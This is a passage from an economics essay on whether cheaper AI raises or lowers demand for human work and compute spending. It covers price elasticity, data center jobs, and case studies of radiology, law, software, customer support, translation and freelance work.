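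Growing demand was also the reason AT&T automated. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so the work of connecting calls grew faster than the number of customers, and large cities needed enormous numbers of operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of mechanical switches to the 1880s, but AT&T managed without them for decades and converted its last exchange in 1978. This case complicates the expectation that human work will expand around a bottleneck, because employers most want to remove bottlenecks that employ a great many people.

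Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website to follow women whose surnames changed when they married. Ten years after the first census, women in cities that had adopted dialing were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, so a third fewer stayed in the job than otherwise would have. Those older than 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Among those who did work, more had lower-paid occupations. The Women's Bureau, a federal agency, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, 33 had found work in other industries, and the other 27 were in neither group.

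Younger women who would have become operators did much better. Their employment rates did not fall, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that their wages did. They became typists and secretaries instead, or took lower-paid jobs serving food. Cheaper telephone calls contributed little to this, since automation raised the telephone industry's productivity only slightly. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not hired secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Depression had hit hard. Automation also affected only about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a typical city, and Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AI could affect a much larger share of employment.

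Horses found no such new work when trucks replaced them. For most of the nineteenth century, railways gave horses work pulling the carts that took freight to and from stations. Trucks could cover the whole journey, so the carts were no longer needed. Americans moved more goods than ever, but horses and mules all but disappeared, even from the farms in Lowrey's figures. Railways affected horses roughly as cash machines affected bank tellers, and trucks affected horses roughly as mobile banking affected tellers.

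### Where the new jobs came from

Most of the jobs that replaced farm and switchboard work were in other trades, many of them new. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures this new work using an index that Census Bureau clerks consult when they classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. The paper compares editions from 1930 to 2018 to find when each job title was added, such as airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, fingernail technician in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010. It estimates that about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added to the index after 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

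That 60 percent is approximate. The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assume that if half of an occupation's titles are new, half of its workers hold them. When they checked this against complete records for 1940, they found that the number of people in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. Some new titles also describe old activities, such as "sommelier," which entered the index in 2010, long after people began recommending wine to diners.

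The kind of invention that brought new job titles matters for AI. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of the tasks workers do and of the goods and services they produce. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor resembles the tasks of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembles a service that nail salons sell. New titles appeared and employment grew where patents resembling goods and services were common. Patents resembling workers' tasks brought no new titles and reduced employment. Over the past four decades, the job losses from these automating patents have grown while the gains from the other kind have not, though the researchers warn that their measures are too coarse for a firm conclusion.

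They also found that new job titles appeared faster in occupations where demand grew, such as personal care for an aging population, and more slowly in occupations that lost customers to Chinese imports. This gives the optimists some support, because a growing market does create specialties for people. But while many of the new specialties before 1980 were in middle-paid factory and office work, since then they have mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid services.

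Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used a language model to describe the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the patents of the time matched each task. Occupations whose tasks matched more closely on average later shrank relative to other occupations. Among occupations with the same average, those whose matches were concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could shift their time to the rest. Their example of a technology that covered nearly all of an occupation's tasks is the telephone switch, whereas a program that files an economist's expense reports covers almost none of the economist's tasks.

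The effect also depended on the type of task. Inventions that resembled manual tasks reduced employment throughout the period, while those that resembled thinking tasks were associated with job growth until about the 1960s and job losses since. Inventions that resembled tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent effect. These comparisons are between occupations, so they show which ones gained relative to others, not whether total employment rose.

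Schmidt and colleagues use the same model to forecast that AI will favor jobs with lower pay, less education and more men, reversing the pattern of the twentieth century. They assume that AI will mainly automate thinking tasks that need little experience. If it also automates those that need a lot of experience, the forecast no longer follows.

### What the growing trades had in common

Cotton mills, steelworks, car factories and, for a while, bank branches all sold something that many people wanted but could not yet afford or easily reach. Each yard of cloth, ton of steel, car or branch also still took human labor, and the workers often had to learn a good deal. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, traced much of the nineteenth-century gain in weaving productivity to better workers, who needed less time to watch over each loom.

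Coal had both features in Jevons's day. Britain burned more of it, and because men cut and loaded much of it by hand, the country needed more miners, over a million by the First World War. The paradox explains the growth in coal use, but the jobs depended on how people mined it. American mines later produced more coal than ever with a fraction of the miners they had once employed.

Machines rarely took over an entire job. Bessen checked 271 occupations from the 1950 census and found only one, elevator operator, that had largely disappeared because of automation by 2010. Others vanished because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because something else replaced it, as with telegraph operators. In that chapter, from a 2017 conference, Bessen expected AI to automate only some of the tasks in most occupations. He limited the argument to the next ten or twenty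 years because markets might become saturated and AI might eventually replace whole occupations.

None of the machines in these cases could also do the new work. A power loom could not keep the mill's books, a cash machine could not talk a shopkeeper through a loan, and a telephone switch could not type a letter. When cheaper cloth or a large supply of available young women gave employers a reason to create new tasks, only people could do them. AI agents can already do all three of these jobs. Autor and colleagues mention in passing that automation may well create new tasks for machines too, and that they could not measure these. Their 60 percent figure counts only the new tasks that went to people.

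## Does cheaper AI raise total spending on compute, and whom does that spending employ?

When a company gives a new task to an AI agent instead of a person, it pays for compute. Sellers measure AI use in tokens, so economists can test the compute version of the Jevons paradox more directly than the jobs version. The test is again whether the price elasticity of demand is above one.

### What buyers do when a price changes

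OpenRouter is a marketplace where app developers can reach hundreds of AI models through one account. Some are open-source models, which any company with enough chips can download and run, so several sellers may offer the same model on the same day at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses these price differences to estimate how strongly buyers respond to price, known as the price elasticity of demand. The paper also uses records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but its elasticity estimates come only from OpenRouter.

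Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 by comparing sellers of the same model, allowing for lasting differences between sellers and for each model's popularity on each day. At that elasticity, a seller that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens and takes in about 1 percent more money. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be above or below one. Without those two allowances, the estimate is 1.08. A plain comparison of prices and sales gives 0.55, which is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more users.

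Even 1.11 probably overstates how much the whole market responds to price, because a seller that cuts its price also draws customers from competitors. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two of its models for about three weeks. Daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold, but OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that most of the share they gained came from other companies' models. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which makes buyers look more sensitive to price than they are.

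Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against the paradox in the short run. They leave open what happens over several years, because firms need time to decide where to use AI.

The response is even weaker in Anthropic's own data. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted a million requests that businesses sent to the company's Claude models in August 2025 by the task involved. Some tasks cost much more than others because they use more tokens. The expensive tasks were more common overall, and computing and mathematical tasks dominated even though they cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks. Among otherwise similar tasks, though, a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use. If that were the elasticity of demand for AI, halving the price would raise use by only 22 percent and cut spending by 39 percent.

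But 0.29 and 1.11 measure different things. Demirer and colleagues measured how buyers choose between sellers of the same model, and buyers can switch sellers easily. Appel and colleagues compared different tasks among customers who had already chosen Claude, and a firm that needs software can't use sales emails instead just because they cost less. Appel and colleagues also measured each task's share of total use, so if Anthropic halved all its prices and every customer then used twice as much Claude, no share would change. Neither figure shows how much more AI the world would buy if all of it got cheaper, though the market-wide elasticity is probably below 1.11 in the short run.

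### Cheaper answers, more expensive models

"The price of AI" can refer to two prices that have moved in opposite directions. One, the price of a fixed level of ability, has fallen. Demirer and colleagues found that a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, became roughly a thousand times cheaper in two years. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, cites MIT researchers who found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost per task falls about thirteenfold.

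The other is the cost of running the best model. The same MIT researchers found that this cost rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because each generation is larger and reasons for longer before it answers. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million tokens on one standard set of tests, at about $10 per task. At low effort, it used about a tenth as many tokens.

Buyers can therefore spend the savings from cheaper tokens on more reasoning about the same problem. A law firm might use ten times as many tokens on each contract without reviewing any more contracts. In the formula for human work, lawyers benefit when clients buy more reviews, so this growth in token use would not help them.

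Most of the money goes to the best models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle 19 percent of the tokens in large companies but receive 4 percent of the spending, according to a survey Dubach cites. Although every level of ability got cheaper during 2025, the average price OpenRouter users paid per token hardly changed because they kept moving to better models.

The average price American businesses paid for AI fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. These figures come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, and were reported by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, and customers had moved to mid-tier models that were good enough. Between early August and September, the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53 to 45 percent.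 Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that several public price indexes had fallen sharply by October.

### Tokens and dollars in 2026

Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. By Dubach's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $560 billion on capital investment in the first three quarters of 2026, including $230 billion in the third quarter, almost four times as much as in the same quarter of 2024. Some of that money went to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centers are the reason for the surge.

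Revenue is growing too, from a much lower base. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 showed revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, calculates from the same filing that sales had grown 13.6-fold. The filing also showed an $80.7 billion net loss, but that came from an accounting revaluation as the company's stock price rose. Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, and its compute commitments total roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

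One popular piece of evidence for the paradox is weaker than it looks. In June, Slok argued that companies were spending more as tokens got cheaper, citing a doubling in Silicon Data's token expenditure index, according to Fortune. Citadel Securities, which uses a slightly different name for the index, describes it as measuring "the price and mix" of the tokens people use. Such an index can double because users move to more expensive models, even if total spending doesn't double. The sellers' revenue, which did rise, is better evidence.

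OpenRouter's data for 2026 show both the boom and the recent slowdown. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, the average price per token fell 83 percent, while paid token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The paradox predicts this rise in total spending as prices fall.

The lower price may account for only part of that growth, though. At an elasticity of 1.11, an 83 percent price cut would raise use about sevenfold. The remaining sixfold increase would have to come from other causes, such as better models, new customers and new kinds of product. Appel and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in the fall of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. When a firm starts using AI because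 it now works well enough, the added spending is not an effect of the lower price.

Spending on OpenRouter then stopped growing. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39 percent while spending stayed flat, so the average price must have fallen by about 28 percent. EconoTimes gives an elasticity of 5.5 for the second quarter and 1.2 for the fourth.

Dubach describes how a buyer could produce this pattern. A bank has set aside $2 million for AI contract review when its vendor cuts token prices tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts, but the head of operations would struggle to persuade the finance chief to raise the budget for a product that has become cheaper. The bank therefore spends the same $2 million, so its elasticity of demand is exactly one.

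*AI Premium*, a paper that uses OpenRouter's data to study stock returns, estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens. Its customers are mostly app developers, and the spending figures leave out free models and direct subscriptions. But Ramp's data, which cover a different group of businesses, also point to a slowdown. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warns that volume may not grow enough to make up for lower prices.

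A few companies account for most of this spending. In July 2026, the top 1 percent of businesses on Ramp spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $11.95, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The top 1 percent provide about 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and in August they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. Total spending could therefore fall if a few hundred firms became more careful, or rise sharply if ordinary firms spent even a hundredth as much as the heaviest users.

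### Could agents make demand more elastic?

Dubach mentions a theory paper that makes the opposite case. When tokens are nearly free, developers can design agents that call a model hundreds of times per task, so demand may rise faster than prices fall.

An agent might need 300 calls to check a small company's taxes, a service worth $30 to the customer. At 20 cents a call, the agent costs $60 to run, and nobody uses it. Savery's steam engine similarly burned little coal in total because it needed so much per job that few people used it. At 5 cents a call, the agent costs $15, and every such company might use it, so demand jumps from nothing to 300 calls per customer. If prices keep falling past the thresholds of many different agents, total demand could stay elastic for years.

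This is the strongest argument that compute spending will keep growing, and it fits the high elasticity in the second quarter. But each agent crosses its threshold only once. When the price drops again, from 5 cents to 1 cent, the tax agent gains few new customers and its users' bills shrink by 80 percent. As with cloth, the overall elasticity depends on whether developers invent new uses faster than prices fall past the thresholds of existing ones. A few weeks of flat spending in November aren't enough to tell whether they will. Growing companies with AI at the center of their product tend to expand their use when prices fall, while large enterprises tend to keep the savings, according to CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) ("AI use surges while spending nearly stalls").

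### Building and running a data center

Spending on compute also employs people, including the electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers who build data centers. In Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, the state legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot facility takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once it opens, about 50 people work there full time, roughly half of them contractors.

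Building a larger site also takes far more people than running it. When Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, the state expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for every $20 million invested.

Employment in the American data center industry as a whole grew from about 306,000 jobs in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. The count also includes data-processing and web-hosting companies, and these gains are spread across services such as photo storage and payroll systems as well as AI.

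The construction jobs depend on compute continuing to grow. If a company doubles its data centers from ten to twenty in two years and then finds that twenty are enough, the people who run them keep their jobs, but the builders are left with only repairs and the replacement of worn-out equipment. So if spending on compute levels off, as it briefly did on OpenRouter, construction work would fall even though compute use stayed at a record high.

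### Chips, power and the AI companies themselves

Most of the money for an AI data center goes to chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a site drawing a gigawatt of power costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Meta planned more than two gigawatts in Louisiana, so that project's original $10 billion must have left out most of the chips.

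Nvidia had about 36,000 employees and $130.5 billion in revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or about 280 employees per billion dollars. More than half of that revenue was profit. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC had about 84,000 employees and $90 billion in revenue in 2024, or about 930 per billion. TSMC said its first plan for three factories in Arizona, a $65 billion investment, would create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or slightly under 100 per billion invested.

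Electricity is a small part of spending on AI data centers. Supplying a one-gigawatt site for a year at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $600 million, while building and equipping it costs more than $50 billion. Power plants also need few workers. Nuclear plants need the most, and the Three Mile Island reactor that its owner is restarting to supply Microsoft had fewer than 700 employees before it closed in 2019. A gas plant of the same capacity needs a few dozen.

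AI companies have small staffs for their revenue. Google had about 32,000 employees when its yearly revenue passed $30 billion, while Anthropic reached similar revenue with about 5,000, or about 170 per billion dollars, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). AI companies spend much of their money on compute. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to leaked accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

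### What a billion dollars pays for

From these figures, we can roughly estimate how much work $1 billion of data center spending supports. At Huang's prices, about $640 million goes to Nvidia and $360 million to buildings, power equipment and cooling.

If the Louisiana site averages 2,500 construction workers over six years, building it takes 15,000 years of work, or 1,500 per billion dollars. At that rate, the $360 million pays for about 550 years. Nvidia's share supports about 180 years of work at Nvidia and perhaps 150 at TSMC and other suppliers, since about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue goes to making its products. Making the transformers, generators and cooling units might bring the total to around 1,000 years.

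| $1 billion spent on | Approximate years of work |
|---|---|
| An AI data center, chips included | 1,000, more than half of it temporary construction |
| An AI company's services | 700 |
| American law offices | 3,000 |
| Pay and benefits alone, at $100,000 a person | 10,000 |

The figure for an AI company adds its own 170 employees to 500 years of work from compute, assuming that half its revenue pays for compute. That share is uncertain, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has overtaken its compute costs. Law offices are a fairer comparison than pay alone, because their revenue also covers rent and partners' profits. They take in roughly $400 billion a year and employ about 1.2 million people. Even so, a dollar that moves from a law office to an AI company supports about a quarter as much work.

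Studies of a data center's economic impact often count the jobs created when its workers spend their wages. Those jobs exist, but lawyers spend their wages too, so counting such jobs on both sides wouldn't change the comparison much.

The best argument on the other side is the scale of the spending. At 1,000 years of work per $1 billion, the $560 billion that the five companies spent in nine months would pay for about 560,000 years of work. Nearly all of that would be additional employment if none of the money had come out of other workers' pay. Much of the money so far has come from the companies' profits and borrowing rather than from customers who have replaced staff. But Dubach argues that AI revenue can catch up with this investment only by drawing on money that now pays for labor, and OpenAI's finance chief has said the company wants business customers to pay for completed work instead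 of tokens.

The elasticity also affects how many of the lost jobs spending on compute can replace. In the earlier example, which assumes an elasticity of 1.5, AI does all of a legal review at a twentieth of the cost, and clients end up spending 4.5 times the old wage bill on compute. If that wage bill was $1 billion, it employed 5,000 lawyers for a year at $200,000 each. Spending $4.5 billion on AI would support about 3,200 years of work, nearly two-thirds as much, though few of the jobs would go to lawyers and many would be in Louisiana or Taiwan. At the elasticity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured, clients would spend only about $1.4 billion, which would support about 1,000 years of work.

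## What has happened to jobs where AI already cuts costs?

Spending on compute creates few jobs for the lawyers or programmers whose work AI takes over, so their prospects depend mostly on how much work is left for them in their own fields. AI already does much of the central task in a few occupations, and there is enough evidence to say roughly what happened to the amount of work, its price and the people who do it.

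| Occupation | Did the amount of work grow? | Did the price fall? | Who did the extra work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Yes | Not because of AI | Radiologists |
| Lawyers | Probably a little | No, hourly rates rose | Lawyers, so far |
| Software developers | Yes | Hard to tell | Experienced developers and AI |
| Customer support agents | Hard to tell | Customers never paid for it | Mostly AI |
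| Translators | Enormously | Often to zero | Machines |
| Freelance writers | Yes, counting text from chatbots | Often to zero | Clients using chatbots |

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He expected software to read scans better than doctors within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and hospitals still had unfilled vacancies. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 percent more than ten years earlier. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his prediction had been too broad, and wrong about the timing but not the direction.

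AI did get good at reading scans, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But most of them look for one thing, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, and a doctor still signs the report. Radiologists also do much more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, overseeing scans and teaching. If AI took over all of the reading and nothing else changed, each scan would take 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time as before, and hospitals would have to perform 56 percent more scans to keep every radiologist as busy.

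Radiology is good evidence against the idea that a job disappears once software can do its best-known task. It's weaker evidence for the Jevons argument, because AI has not yet cut the price of having a scan read. Insurers still pay for a radiologist's time, and the number of scans is growing mainly because the population is aging and doctors order more of them.

### Lawyers

*AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) makes the most detailed case that cheap AI will mean more work for lawyers. Chang expects people who could never afford a lawyer to start hiring one, and existing clients to ask for more thorough work, which courts and clients will then come to expect. Chang also predicts that AI will create new tasks, such as checking its output for invented facts, and that lawmakers will write more complicated rules once it costs less to comply with them.

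There is a lot of unmet need for legal help. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Federally funded legal aid organizations turn away about half of the nearly two million requests they get each year. Chang writes that 77 percent of potential demand lies outside today's $437 billion legal market, but the source for that figure is a podcast from 2020.

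But need only creates jobs for lawyers if somebody pays them. Chang grants that a poor family may be no more able to pay $25 an hour than $250, and expects legal aid groups to pay instead. If AI cuts the labor cost of defending a tenant by 80 percent, a clinic can defend five tenants for what it used to spend on one. That would help tenants a great deal, but the clinic's budget is fixed, like the bank's in Dubach's example, so it would employ no more lawyers than before, and slightly fewer after paying for the AI.

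Technology may also meet some of the unmet need without a lawyer. One of Chang's examples of technology that widens access is A2J Author, a tool that courts and legal aid groups use to build online help for people without a lawyer. People have used it more than seven million times across 42 states.

Chang's historical examples are stronger. Federal appeals courts used to limit briefs to fifty pages, a rule from the days of typewriters. By 1998 the committee that revised the rule considered the limit "virtually meaningless", because lawyers with computers could fit so much more text on a page. Lawyers used the time that word processors saved to write longer documents. Similarly, after the Lexis database arrived in 1973, they did more thorough research instead of billing fewer hours. In both cases, though, a person still did the additional writing or searching. If a client now wants every contract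 checked against a thousand others, AI can do the work almost alone.

Employment figures for lawyers look healthy so far. Chang reports that 93.4 percent of 2024 law graduates had a job within ten months, the highest rate on record, and that law firms hired over 12 percent more of them than the year before. The United States had 864,800 lawyers in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 4 percent more by 2034. Chang's argument that these numbers would already be falling if AI threatened lawyers' jobs seems premature. Large firms usually recruit students about two years before they graduate, so many of the class of 2024 got their offers before ChatGPT existed. Only 30 percent of lawyers used AI in 2024, according to the American Bar Association.

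The argument also depends on falling prices, but large American law firms raised their hourly rates by about 7 percent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters. Clients may still pay less per contract if each one takes fewer hours, but nobody publishes that price.

One recent sign favors Chang. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that corporate and contract law gained about half a percentage point of all job posts on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Immigration and international law gained almost as much. Both gains are large for small categories, but these are shares of all posts, so they could have risen simply because clients posted fewer jobs of other kinds.

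### Software developers and customer support agents

People are clearly producing more software. Developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, saved nearly a billion changes in 2025, about 25 percent more than in 2024. AI wrote a good part of that code. It is hard to say whether software got cheaper, because it has no natural unit whose price economists could follow, as they can with a yard of cloth.

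Between 2023 and 2025, the number of computer programmers in the United States fell by more than a quarter, while the number of software developers barely changed, according to federal data that The Washington Post analyzed. Federal statisticians classify people who mostly write code to someone else's design as programmers, and people who also work out what to build as developers.

Customer support doesn't fit the Jevons argument very well, because callers never paid for answers. Cheaper answers might make a company more willing to offer help overnight, but they won't give customers more problems to call about. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had hurt quality, and Klarna started hiring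 people for support again. The chief executive of Salesforce, an American software company, said in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

### Did AI take jobs from the youngest workers?

Developers and support agents are also the main examples in the best-known study of AI and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The study uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to September 2025, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

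By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers kept growing. Employment of young customer service agents followed a similar pattern. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6 percent, while employment of older workers rose 6 to 9 percent. Young health aides, whose work is hard for AI to do, gained jobs faster than older ones.

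A general slump in technology companies could explain some of this, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell 16 percent relative to that of young workers in the least exposed fifth. The gap for older workers was small and could have been chance. Pay hardly differed, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring less instead of paying less.

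They also used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to sort occupations by whether people mostly hand tasks over to AI or work on them together with it. Young people lost jobs in occupations where tasks are mostly handed over, but gained jobs where people mostly work with AI. They suggest this is because AI has learned what is written down, which is also most of what a new graduate knows, while experienced workers know things that nobody recorded.

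In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think that AI did not cause the fall in vacancies in the occupations most exposed to it. Using 238 million American job postings, they found that vacancies in these occupations peaked in March and April of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out and just as the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest rate increases in forty years. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which high interest rates hurt more than most, compared with fewer than 2 percent of workers in the least exposed occupations.

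The timing after ChatGPT's release also looks odd, because almost half of the fall in young developers' and support agents' jobs had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI released the interface companies needed to build their own applications only that March, and it didn't release a version of ChatGPT with business-grade security until August. Few large companies reorganize their staff around a new product within six months.

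Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers. If an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year and fires nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues age into it. In the postings data, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilized sooner.

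This is a good reply, but it covers only part of the evidence. If almost half of the decline came before June 2023, slightly more than half came afterward, when companies could buy the tools. The Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024, and a year later employment among young developers had not recovered. Interest rates also don't easily explain why young people did badly in jobs where workers hand tasks to AI and well in jobs where workers use it alongside their own work. But the comparison within firms can't rule out that expensive borrowing made a bank postpone its software projects while it kept hiring cashiers.

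The two sides also disagree about 2020. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings for exposed occupations fell further than others during the pandemic, before generative AI, which suggests that these jobs are more sensitive to bad times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment in that period. Both findings could be right, because the first study counted vacancies and the second counted people on payrolls.

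The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that jobs for young people had declined in Denmark too, but that workplaces using AI had not driven the decline. So interest rates probably caused most of the early losses in America, though the later ones are harder to explain without AI.

### Translators, writers and other freelancers

Cheap AI has been available for translation longer than for any other job. Google said in 2016 that its free service translated more than 100 billion words a day. A professional translates perhaps 2,500 words a day, so matching that would have taken about 40 million translators, many times more than the world has. Once translation was free, people wanted enormous amounts of it, and machines did nearly all the work.

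Some of the paid work disappeared as well. Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in early 2024, and 36 percent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, while 43 percent said their work now earned them less. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, but evidence from freelance websites is consistent with the survey. Teutloff and colleagues, cited in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24 percent.

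Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people ask ChatGPT to do with what businesses hire freelancers for. Content writing makes up about 14 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled but only about 1 percent of Upwork posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Presumably, people who once paid a freelancer for a product description now get a draft from ChatGPT. People use ChatGPT less often for video and animation, and posts for that work grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site.

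The comparison was repeated for 63 kinds of freelance work. In 43 of them, the kinds that people often do with ChatGPT lost ground on Upwork and the others gained. The remaining 20 went the other way, so substitution is common but not universal.

In the report, clients set budgets about 52 percent higher for jobs that involve AI, such as connecting a chatbot to a company's website or making a video with AI tools, than for other jobs of the same type posted in the same month. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, at almost the same hourly rate. Chin and colleagues compare this to the rebound effect.

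Clients who hire for AI work are hiring for longer, which would fit the optimists' prediction, since they are buying more human hours. But the comparison is between two kinds of job at the same time, not the same job before and after AI. A business that wants a chatbot built may simply have a bigger project than one that wants a logo. And if content writing posts fell twice as fast as posts overall, then posts overall fell too, so fewer clients are hiring.

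### What the same firms spend on freelancers and on AI

Job posts show only what clients asked for, while Ramp's records of corporate spending, used earlier as evidence on tokens, show what businesses paid. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), by Ramp's director of applied sciences, follows thousands of businesses from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Each had paid a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending, because payments to Google or Microsoft could be for other products.

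The share of the businesses' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that had paid a marketplace in the spring of 2022 paid none in the spring of 2025.

Those totals don't show that one replaced the other, so Stevens compared businesses that had relied heavily on freelancers with businesses that had barely used them, before and after ChatGPT's release. If AI replaces freelancers, the first group should cut back on freelancers more and spend more on AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users of freelancers had cut the share of their budget spent on freelancers by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised the share spent on AI by 0.8 points more. They also started spending on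 AI earlier.

Stevens divides the change in AI spending by the change in freelance spending to estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work. The estimate is 3 cents for the heaviest users and 30 cents for the next group, though the second group's result is solid only in the last quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is somewhere in between. The paper gives the saving as 20 to 25 times, which doesn't quite match its own numbers. Three cents on the dollar would be a saving of 33 times, and 0.8 points divided by 15 gives about 5 cents, or 19 times.

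Whether the employment condition holds depends heavily on where in this range AI's cost falls. If AI does 90 percent of a job and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, human work grows to 2.2 times its old level when AI costs 3 cents for each dollar of labor it replaces, but shrinks to 0.44 times that level when AI costs 30 cents.

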